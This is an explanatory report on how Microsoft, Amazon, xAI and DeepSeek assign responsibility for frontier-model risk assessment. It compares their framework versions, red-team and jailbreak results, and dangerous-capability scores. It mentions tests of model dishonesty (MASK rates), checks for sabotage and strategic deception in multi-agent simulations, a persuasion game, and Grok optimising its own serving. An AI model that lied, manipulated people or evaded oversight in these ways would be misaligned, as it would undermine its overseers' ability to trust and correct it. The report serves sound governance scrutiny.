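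Microsoft publishes many figures about its governance programme, but those for reviews and red-team operations cover all its products and don't show how many people assess models under the framework or how many such assessments they have completed. A programme this large can probably draw on more specialists than a small unit could, but it is also harder to tell who was responsible for any one model.

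### What the model reports disclose

Microsoft promises to publish each model's "risk classification", along with information about its capabilities, limitations and relevant evaluations. Its reports on two models from 2026 show how far it has kept this promise.

Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, to selected customers on 2 June 2026 and opened a public preview in August. According to the technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), Microsoft AI's own red teamers, a mix of safety researchers and outside annotators, ran over 2,170 attack scenarios across 25 policy categories. The company's AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model independently, focusing on automated attacks, misuse for hacking, mental health and languages other than English. Microsoft AI used the results to retrain the model, and the rate of successful attacks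 fell by roughly 22% across its priority categories.

These tests covered ways to get round the model's refusals. Tests of what the model could contribute to a catastrophe, which Microsoft AI calls "dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations", were "out of scope for this release". The most adaptive attacks got past MAI-Thinking-1's defences 26.8% of the time, about as often as they succeeded against Anthropic's models. To judge the risk, one would therefore also need to know how useful the answers would be to someone who got through, which the report doesn't measure.

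The other documents don't provide the missing information. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* names no assessor, gives no risk level, and refers readers to the technical report for safety. The model's page in Microsoft's catalogue, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that the company hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight or outside controls. Microsoft's transparency report covers the model briefly and doesn't mention an assessment under the framework.

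One explanation is that MAI-Thinking-1 was too small for the framework to apply. According to its technical report, the model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before the reinforcement learning stage. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's threshold is ten times higher. However, this estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps, so the total could be above the EU threshold.

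Or perhaps the framework did apply, but the leading indicators were too weak to trigger a deeper assessment, although Microsoft AI says the model matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a demanding software engineering benchmark. Microsoft may also have done a deeper assessment later and not published it. Microsoft could have settled this by stating whether the model was in scope.

The report on the other model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, comes closer to what the framework describes. In July 2026, Microsoft released this small model, designed to find and fix security flaws, only to approved customers of its code-scanning system, MDASH. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) names the AI Red Team as the assessor and describes a four-part assessment. The team began with benchmarks that "can serve as leading indicators of cyber capability", such as writing malware and developing working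 exploits. It then ran an automated system that drew on more than a million conversations designed to break the safeguards. Microsoft's security experts tested the model by hand, including in realistic attack scenarios, and an unnamed outside party did its own assessment and reported no critical findings.

The card is much more informative than the material on MAI-Thinking-1 and uses the framework's vocabulary, but it doesn't cite the framework, give a risk level or identify who approved the release. Some of the results suggest limited danger. The model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits. But MDASH's score for analysing real software flaws rose from 88.4% to 95.95% after Microsoft replaced 80% of the existing models in MDASH with this one. Under the framework, testers are meant to consider such combinations, so the rating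 could depend on whether they scored the model alone or as part of MDASH. Readers can't tell which they did, or whether they rated the model at all.

In November 2026 Microsoft announced more models, including a larger coding model and a new cyber model that it said had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark. It also confirmed it was developing a general-purpose frontier model. That model will probably need more computing power than MAI-Thinking-1, and if it exceeds the legal thresholds, Microsoft will have to apply its framework to it.

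## Who administers the framework at Amazon?

At Amazon, a small in-house team tests the company's models for severe risks, and senior executives have to review a model only if that team finds it has crossed a threshold. Amazon set out this arrangement in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which it published in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit in Paris. It promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. The 2025 version still appears to be in force, though Amazon may have reviewed it and found nothing to change.

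Amazon has published more of its test results than Microsoft has. It names the testers, gives the models' scores and describes what outside reviewers concluded. But it hasn't identified anyone who approved a release.

### When senior executives get involved

Amazon tracks three dangers and sets one threshold for each. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can act as an expert instructor and enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what existing research and tools allow. It crosses the cyberattack threshold if it can enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of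 frontier models that would pose severe risks.

Staff begin with a *maximal capability evaluation*, which should find the most a model can do. They use benchmarks, attacks by specialist red teams, and uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. If the model crosses a threshold, the testers must report this to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel.

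The development team then adds safeguards. Amazon's senior leaders review the plan, check how staff will measure whether the safeguards work, and approve them. Staff retest the model with the safeguards in place, and the leaders consider the results in a "go/no-go decision". Amazon promises that if the safeguards aren't good enough, it won't deploy the model until it has found better ones.

Amazon's process includes two people from outside the development team, whereas at Meta both people with authority over a model's risk work in the division that builds it. However, Amazon doesn't say whether the three recipients of the report are also the leaders who make the decision, whether they have to agree, or whether any of them can block a release alone. "Legal counsel" could mean the company's most senior lawyer or one who advises the model developers every day.

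The executives' review also starts late. Amazon promises that staff will review the results for every frontier model before launch, but it doesn't say which staff, and it requires a report to the executives only after a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon has a single threshold for each danger and no rule for doubtful cases, whereas Meta and Microsoft have intermediate risk levels, and OpenAI and Meta have treated models as high risk because they couldn't rule out the danger. If two virologists disagreed about whether an Amazon model had crossed a threshold, the testers could settle the dispute without telling any executive.

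Amazon's commitments mainly concern public release. It doesn't promise to restrict internal use of a model that crosses a threshold, or to pause the model's development, which Microsoft promises to do if it can't reduce the risk. This matters most for automated AI research, since a model that can replace researchers could start doing so long before any customer has access to it. The governance rules also give no role to the board or internal auditors and include no channel for staff to report breaches.

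### The testers and the governance teams

Amazon doesn't name the testing team in its framework, but two evaluation reports list the testers' affiliation as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI". Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested what was then Amazon's most capable model in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Krishna, Memelli and colleagues tested a later model in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

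Seven people signed the first report and eight signed the second. Five signed both, so Amazon has named ten people in all. Unnamed staff also helped, including Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams, and some of the ten may have had other duties, so ten is not a headcount. Still, the signatures suggest that a small group ran the evaluations and that its core stayed the same from one model to the next.

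The team's name suggests that it belonged to the group that built the Nova models. If so, the senior vice president who receives its warnings may also have headed its department. The reports don't show whom the team answered to.

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire the company completed for the OECD, describes two other groups. A central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy reviews, updates and compliance across the company. Other Responsible AI teams write requirements for the staff who build AI products and assess those staff's progress in meeting them.

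Amazon doesn't say whether anyone in these groups checks that the testers followed the framework, although the groups look like a second line of defence. Their assessments cover qualities including fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. Amazon promised to make the framework part of its company-wide governance programme so that people across the company could see whether staff were complying with it. An auditor could use this, but Amazon hasn't published any findings. For most questions about severe risks, the questionnaire refers readers back to the framework.

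Amazon uses automated detection and content filters to monitor its Nova models after release. However, Bedrock, the cloud service through which customers use them, neither stores nor reviews customers' prompts or the models' answers. This protects customers' privacy, but presumably also means that staff can't look back through old conversations to find someone who spent weeks working towards a weapon.

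### What the tests found

The two evaluations used many of the same benchmarks, so it is possible to compare three Nova models. These are the scores that Krishna and colleagues reported in January 2026:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons (WMDP) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
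| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Written answers about laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges, without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges, with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The virology result is the most worrying. Expert virologists average 22.1% on this test, even with internet access, and both newer models scored higher. Krishna and colleagues report the experts' score but don't discuss what the models' higher scores imply. Beating the experts doesn't prove that a novice could make a virus with Nova's help, since the test covers only one part of the work. But Meta rated Muse Spark high risk after it beat human experts on tests of this kind. The 2025 report on Nova Premier didn't include the virology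 test.

Amazon asked Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, to do testing beyond the benchmarks. For Nova Premier, Nemesys selected 120 biology questions and had three experts score each answer. The model directly answered 78 of the questions, including 44 (61%) of those that experts said it should definitely not answer. Its direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. According to Krishna and colleagues, Nemesys concluded from a limited, exploratory analysis that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

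Nemesys ran a much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys placed the model below the threshold overall, but found that the model gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by extending its safety filters and its monitoring of these topics. Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the effect was, or how they distinguished this "meaningful" help from the "material" help that would count towards the threshold.

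A single threshold works badly for this kind of finding. The result was serious enough for Amazon to add safeguards, but the model was below the threshold, so the testers were not required to tell the three executives. They may have done so anyway, but with an intermediate risk level, telling them would have been mandatory.

### Tests with the safeguards switched on

The maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure what a model can do before safeguards limit it, but some of the tests of Nova Premier measured the model and its safeguards together. In one hacking challenge, the model worked out how to attack a program, but content filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. Amazon's cybersecurity teams also tried to get it to write malware that could evade detection and to find flaws in older, unpatched versions of open-source software. The teams concluded that the model met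 the safety requirements because, according to Krishna and colleagues, it refused or the filters intervened.

This is good evidence about the safeguards but weak evidence about the model's abilities. If filters lower a model's score, the model can appear to be below a threshold that it would cross without them. The testers would then have nothing to report, and the executives would never review the safeguards that the result depended on.

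METR, which had given Amazon feedback on the framework while it was being written, noticed the same problem. It reviewed the evidence on automated AI research for both models. For Nova Premier, it read the full transcripts of six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and re-scored the model's solutions. Each one either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. METR also read logs of simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed, and saw no sabotage or strategic deception. Because the filters had been running, it recommended repeating some of the tests without them.

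Amazon had used a group of AI models to score those simulations, and they flagged behaviour for review in 56% of them, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues report that, on review, none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold. They suggest that a more capable model has more complex interactions, so more of them can be flagged. That could be right, but it would also be a reason to examine the next model more closely, and the report on Nova 2.0 Lite gives no results from such simulations.

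According to its statement on Nova 2.0 Lite, METR received RE-Bench transcripts, benchmark scores, and information from Amazon to help rule out that the testers had badly underestimated the model. Neither METR nor Amazon says whether anyone had repeated the tests without safeguards. Amazon also told METR the longest possible time between first using the model internally and releasing it publicly, which helped METR judge the risk from internal use. METR independently concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but it relied mostly on tests that Amazon had run.

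No outside organisation reviewed the cyber results in either report. Amazon's testers evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, a platform with realistic simulated computer networks, and found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security. The low Cybench scores support their conclusion that the model was far from the threshold. A score of 10% means it solved four of the 40 challenges without guidance. Meta reported 92.9% for Muse Spark 1.1 on the same benchmark, although the two companies may have set up the test differently.

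Krishna and colleagues declared both models safe for public release. They wrote that the external reviewers agreed, but they report a conclusion from METR on only one of the three dangers and from Nemesys on only one other. Amazon doesn't describe a launch review or an executive's decision for either model. The people who ran the tests therefore also decided whether each model crossed the threshold, and theirs is the only public judgment on its release.

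The second report is dated 27 January 2026, when Nova 2.0 Lite was already generally available. Krishna and colleagues also applied its findings to Nova Act, a browser automation product that runs on a customised version of the model, but they don't report testing that version separately. Amazon promises to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could make them meaningfully more capable, but doesn't say who decides whether customising a model counts as such an update.

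### Who fills the roles now?

In December 2025, Amazon put the development of its large AI models under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president who also took charge of its custom chips and quantum computing. It appointed Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, to lead the Frontier Model Research team. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) describes this change and the job cuts in Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) organisation. Some of the cuts were in post-training, when developers teach a model, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests.

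Amazon then scaled back work on most of its Nova models. Business Insider reported in July 2026, according to eWeek, that Amazon was only maintaining Nova Premier and three others while it concentrated on a new frontier model. Amazon kept developing Nova 2 Lite and scheduled Premier's retirement for 14 September.

DeSantis is almost certainly the senior vice president for model development. He still held the post in December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). He would therefore be one of the three people told if a model crossed a threshold, and Abbeel's team would probably have to add the safeguards. Because DeSantis also runs the chip business, he has a second commercial reason to want a model released if Amazon has built it to run well on those chips. This makes the Chief Security Officer and the lawyer more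 important, since they are the only people in the process who work outside his department.

It is less clear where the testers now work. They may have moved into Abbeel's team, stayed with the remaining Nova models or joined another Responsible AI team. eWeek doesn't mention them among the job cuts, but its list is incomplete. Amazon's framework assigns the work to "the team performing the Critical Capability Threshold evaluations", a description that would still apply if Amazon replaced the team's members or cut their number.

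### Ergo

Amazon (2026) announced its new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 at its re:Invent conference. Abbeel's team signed the announcement and described Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model" for software engineering and for agents that carry out long tasks alone. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, called it "in the mix on the frontier" (ITPro, *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model*, 2026). Amazon applies its framework to frontier models without defining the term, but Ergo should qualify by the company's own description.

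Ergo is also probably much better at programming than the Nova models. It solved 65.4% of a private set of software engineering tasks that Amazon kept out of its training data, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Writing and debugging complex software takes many of the skills needed to find and exploit its flaws, so the reassuring cyber results for Nova 2.0 Lite are little evidence of Ergo's cyber abilities.

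It isn't clear whether anyone tested Ergo against the three thresholds. According to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*, Amazon assessed the model for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy. None of these is a category in the framework, although tests for harmful content could include questions about weapons. The framework commits the company to publishing information about its safety evaluation in connection with the launch, for example in the model's documentation. A full report may follow, as one did for Nova 2.0 Lite.

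A late report would matter more for Ergo because Amazon has published the weights. The licence lets people run, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy, and anyone who hosts it is responsible for securing their own copy. Krishna and colleagues based their conclusion that Nova 2.0 Lite was safe partly on its filters and continuous monitoring, and Amazon dealt with the radiological finding in the same way. Amazon can still filter what people do with Ergo on Bedrock, but it cannot filter or monitor copies on other people's computers.

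When a model's weights are released, the safeguards that remain are mostly in its training. Amazon says it removes dangerous material from its training data and makes models resistant to attempts to undo their safety training. Tse and colleagues are sceptical about the second measure and recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. Amazon wrote its thresholds when it was releasing models through its own cloud service, and they don't distinguish between cloud and open-weight releases.

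DeSantis said the long gap before Ergo came about because Amazon had "needed some time to retool" (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). He was talking about how quickly the company could release models. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon now plans to train larger ones. The testers will need to keep up with that pace, and Amazon hasn't said who they are or how many remain.

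## Who administers the framework at xAI?

xAI has published four versions of its framework without naming a person, post or team that administers it. Every version mentions risk owners, but xAI doesn't identify them in any of the four, and the current version, in force since 30 June 2026, doesn't say who judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 to develop the Grok models. Since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company.

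### Which company is responsible?

SpaceX bought xAI in an all-share deal worth $250 billion, according to Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that the combined company listed its shares in June and that xAI became SpaceXAI in July. By November the division was called SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

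The merger and the first name change don't seem to have altered who is legally responsible. XAI LLC issued the June framework, four months after the merger. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both describe SpaceXAI as a name under which XAI LLC does business. XAI LLC was therefore responsible for the framework at least until August. The November name may also refer to XAI LLC, or SpaceX may have moved the work to a different legal entity.

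Practical authority probably lies higher up. Michael Nicolls is president of the AI division, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), and Musk is chief executive of SpaceX. The framework mentions neither man nor SpaceX, so an outsider can't tell from it whether SpaceX's lawyers, auditors or directors have any say over a Grok release.

### Four versions of the framework

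xAI (2025) published the first version as a draft in February 2025. It applied only to future models "not currently in development". The draft came closest to dividing up responsibility, because xAI said it intended to appoint a risk owner for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also listed benchmarks with limits, though these were placeholders. The limit for VCT, the virology troubleshooting test that Amazon also uses, was "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI would treat its safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits.

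xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed the deadline of 10 May, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported, and published the update on 20 August.

In the August version, xAI (2025) applied the framework to its existing models and set its first firm limits. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its rate of dishonesty had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI now described risk owners as an existing practice but no longer listed the three areas. It also dropped the placeholder limits for VCT and similar tests but kept using the tests.

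Both firm limits apply to how often Grok refuses and how often it lies, not to how much it knows about making weapons. Measuring refusals is reasonable for a model that runs on xAI's own servers. But the earlier limits could have worked as capability thresholds, requiring stronger protection for a very knowledgeable model however well it refused. The August version had no numerical limit of that kind.

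xAI (2025) published the third version on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared that it complied with that law. xAI kept both limits and gave the risk owners two more tasks, which were to monitor for serious incidents and to carry out "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". It also described reviews before deployment, in which staff consider benchmark results and how well the safeguards work, and reviews before extensive internal use. This was the only version that made particular people responsible for checking compliance. However, they were the same people who had to reduce the risks, which puts the first and third lines of defence in the same hands.

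| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Planned, for example one for each of three areas | Responsible for reducing risks | Also monitor for incidents and audit compliance | Reduce risks and monitor for incidents |
| Numerical limits | Placeholders | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted answers; dishonest in fewer than half of MASK cases | Same as August | None stated |
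| Who approves release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who checks compliance | Not stated | Not stated | Risk owners | Unnamed "legal and compliance reviews" |

### What xAI added and removed in June 2026

xAI (2026) rewrote the framework in the vocabulary of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, the only chapter of the code that it signed. The new version describes a more thorough process. It covers four main risks, adding harmful manipulation to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and may run smaller ones after an update or a serious incident. For each risk, staff gather evidence from outside the model, test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.

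xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. Earlier versions of the framework allowed for a release if its expected benefits outweighed the risk revealed by a particular benchmark, but xAI has removed that exception.

However, xAI doesn't define "acceptable". It has removed the two limits and the names of the benchmarks, and it refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without saying what they are or who applies them. xAI says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but doesn't specify whose judgment.

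If Heron were a Grok model, nobody outside xAI could say who would hear the dispute between the two virologists. It might be a risk owner, an engineer who trained the model, or Musk.

The governance section is two sentences long. In it, xAI says it has internal structures and practices designed to comply with the law and carry out the framework. These include managing risks throughout a model's life and continuing legal and compliance reviews of the "risk management functions". This suggests that lawyers or compliance staff check the work of whoever manages the risks, which would be a second line of defence. That would be better than having risk owners audit themselves if the reviewers are independent and competent, but xAI doesn't say whether they are.

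Risk owners now appear only in the section on incident reporting. They are still responsible for reducing identified risks and watching for serious incidents, but no longer for auditing. xAI has never said that they can stop a release.

xAI also removed a promise to its staff. In all three earlier versions, employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The June version lists "employee escalation" as one way to learn of incidents, and anonymous reporting channels as something that monitoring after release may include. It doesn't mention retaliation. Employees may still have that protection under the law or another company policy.

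xAI may have an internal version of the framework that contains the missing numbers and names. Earlier versions of the framework reserved xAI's right to remove information from its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and to show fuller versions to vetted testers and government agencies. The most recent Grok model card suggests that at least some thresholds exist.

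### Who tests Grok?

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the August 2025 framework. xAI had already released the model without a report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. The card is short and lists no author except xAI.

xAI tested how readily Grok 4 helped with crimes, how often it deceived or flattered people, and what it could contribute to an attack. It removed the model's safeguards for the last group of tests. Grok 4 scored 60% on the written questions in VCT, far above the average for expert virologists, and 47% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, where experts average 38.4%. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and added filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. With these in place, it concluded that Grok 4 posed a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of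 control. It didn't say who had reached this conclusion.

Grok 4's dishonesty rate on MASK was 43%, just inside the 50% limit that xAI published on the same day. Meta's Muse Spark also only just met a new limit, but there is less reason to suspect that xAI fitted its limit to the model, because it had already used 50% as its example in the February draft, months before it released Grok 4. The limit is very loose in any case, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Grok 4's model card gives no result for the other limit, on restricted biology and chemistry questions. It reports a broader test of refusals, in which Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests. A second AI model graded the answers, and xAI reused this test for Grok 4.20, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

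The Grok 4.6 card, published a year after Grok 4's, is much longer, at 41 pages. Most of it is about programming, engineering and office work. These are the results most relevant to the framework:

| | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 60%, written questions only | 67% |
| Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks (WMDP) | 79% | 90% |
| Practical hacking | 43% on Cybench | 80% on CyberGym, a different test |
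| Dishonesty | 43% on MASK | 2% on a rescored version of MASK |
| Persuading another model to say a secret word | Succeeded in 12% of games | Not reported |
| Outside testers of hacking ability | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Conclusion | Low overall risk | Below the framework's thresholds for dangerous knowledge |

xAI still measures Grok's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, which avoids the problem METR found in Amazon's tests. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and reports that they confirmed its own findings on hacking.

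In the card, xAI thanks 14 organisations for running benchmarks, including Artificial Analysis, Databricks and Harvey. Nearly all of them measured how useful Grok is for work. The card links only Scale AI to a safety test, which checked whether Grok refuses radiological and nuclear requests. The evaluators who tested Grok's hacking ability are anonymous. They may have asked for anonymity, as a government body might, but without their names readers cannot judge their expertise or independence.

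The conclusion on biology is hard to check. According to the card, Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, and VCT is one of the tests that count towards them. But the card cites the June framework, which doesn't state any thresholds. If VCT has a threshold of its own, it must be above 67%, about three times the average for expert virologists. The only threshold xAI has published for VCT is the 15% in its first draft, and it may have meant that for a model with its safeguards switched on. xAI may have good reasons to worry less about high scores than Meta does, such as evidence that they don't lead to successful laboratory work, but it hasn't said what its thresholds are or who set them.

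The August card's safety results don't cover harmful manipulation or automated AI research. xAI made harmful manipulation one of its four main risks in June, but the card doesn't include a persuasion test like the one for Grok 4. Amazon has a threshold for automated AI research. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours looking for ways to speed up its own responses. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, and xAI put three into the service that customers use. The card presents this as a useful ability, and xAI's framework doesn't list automated AI research as a risk, except perhaps indirectly under loss of control.

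xAI revised the card five days after publishing it and corrected the results of several tests, including three on safety: compliance with hacking requests, responses about self-harm, and dishonesty. Somebody was evidently still checking the work, which is a good sign. But the first version, which accompanied the launch, contained incorrect safety results.

### The staff

The cards and the framework don't give the number of people who do this work. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page states that the company evaluates safety from the start of a model's training to its deployment and actively hires safety researchers. The June framework describes looking for threats as "part of our ongoing model development work", so the engineers who build Grok may also do much of the safety testing.

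Devin Kim, an engineer who helped develop Grok and left xAI in September 2025, sued the company in California in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly criticised xAI for not making safety a priority, and worried that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented on the suit when the article appeared. Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

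These are one side's allegations, and Kim has an interest in the outcome. Still, biology was also xAI's highest concern a month before he left. That same month, xAI promised to protect staff who anonymously reported breaches of the framework. Kim seems to have made his criticisms openly, so the promise may not have covered him even if his account is accurate.

Reports of other departures cover the whole company. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that half of its founding team had left by February 2026. Infobae reported that by May more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, including the leaders of work on programming and on Grok's voice. At least 11 of them joined Meta. In November SpaceX cut about 60 jobs from the team that made Grok's image and video generator.

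None of these reports shows how many safety staff left. A company can lose its video team without affecting its tests for biological weapons, but losing researchers matters more if the same people build and test the models. An experienced engineer who leaves may take knowledge of how to get the most out of Grok, which testers need to draw out its full capabilities.

Testers also need computing power, and pressure to use it for other things has grown since the merger. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's arrangements are reportedly worth about $3.1 billion a month. IBTimes UK, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that Musk asked engineers to justify their use of the company's chips and warned that people could lose their jobs for wasting them. He also reportedly cared more about revenue per chip than benchmark scores.

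There is no evidence that this has reduced safety testing. But anyone who wanted a week of computing time to test whether Grok could help make a virus would have to argue that the test should take priority over serving paying customers. The head of a dedicated preparedness unit would be the obvious person to make that case, but at xAI it might fall to a risk owner, if one still covers biology.

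## Who assesses severe risks at Chinese AI developers?

The public doesn't know who assesses severe risks at most Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek and ByteDance became partial exceptions in late 2026. DeepSeek published a frontier safety framework on 3 December that requires a committee of at least seven people to approve its more capable models before the company publishes their weights. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, created a department for alignment and preparedness inside Seed, the division that builds its models, but it doesn't appear to have published a framework for that department to apply.

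The Chinese state does some of the work that American companies describe in their frameworks. It registers AI services, writes safety standards and tests models, so a company could take safety seriously without publishing a document like Microsoft's. However, most of its binding rules concern the content that AI services produce, and few concern whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Promises and publications

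Three Chinese developers, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments. None had fulfilled them by 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and none appears to have published a framework since.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely resemble those made in Seoul. They signed through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that 13 companies made separate commitments on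 AI agent safety in February 2026.

These signatures poorly predicted who would publish a framework. DeepSeek hadn't signed in Seoul and didn't renew its promise in China, but it published one before any of the three companies that had promised to.

Chinese developers also publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and in nine of those the result was available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

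The percentage probably makes the companies look a little worse than they are. The count begins in 2021, before most developers anywhere were testing for severe risks, and minor releases count the same as flagships. The companies may also have run tests privately. But a published safety result may not concern severe risks, so fewer than 31 models could have published tests for biological or cyber danger.

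### DeepSeek's policy

According to IT Home's Chinese-language report *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek's document is called a summary of its policy on managing systemic AI risks, so the company presumably has a longer internal version. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. xAI's June framework covers almost the same risks, and both companies seem to have borrowed from European rules, where "systemic risk" is the legal term.

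DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with both the strongest open-weight model and the most capable model in the world. It does this separately for each of the four risks, so a model can be in different tiers for biology and hacking.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model must pass a safety assessment. DeepSeek may then offer it as a service and publish its weights |
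| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Staff compare the risk with DeepSeek's "red lines" and add safeguards, and the release needs explicit approval. Before publishing weights, staff must also test the model without safeguards and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Staff compare the risk with the red lines. DeepSeek can publish the weights only with written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

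DeepSeek rates a model L2 for biology if it beats every open-weight model at biology but is weaker than the best closed models. Staff must test an L2 model without the filters that protect DeepSeek's website and API. An AI Technology Ethics Committee must then approve the model before DeepSeek publishes its weights, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

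DeepSeek assesses downloadable models and its own online services separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its rules therefore suit open-weight models better than Amazon's single set of thresholds.

There is a good argument for comparing models with each other instead of setting a fixed threshold. If anyone can already download a model that is better at virology than Heron, publishing Heron gives an attacker very little. It is also easier to test whether one model outperforms another than whether either could help a novice make a virus. Microsoft similarly considers what people can get elsewhere when it rates a model.

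The drawback is that the standard moves whenever somebody releases a stronger open-weight model. If a rival published a model that could guide a novice through making a virus, the next DeepSeek model could be nearly as dangerous and still be L1, so it wouldn't need the committee's approval. It would still have to pass a safety assessment, but DeepSeek would be partly relying on the rival's judgement. If several developers had such a rule, each could point to the others' releases to justify its own.

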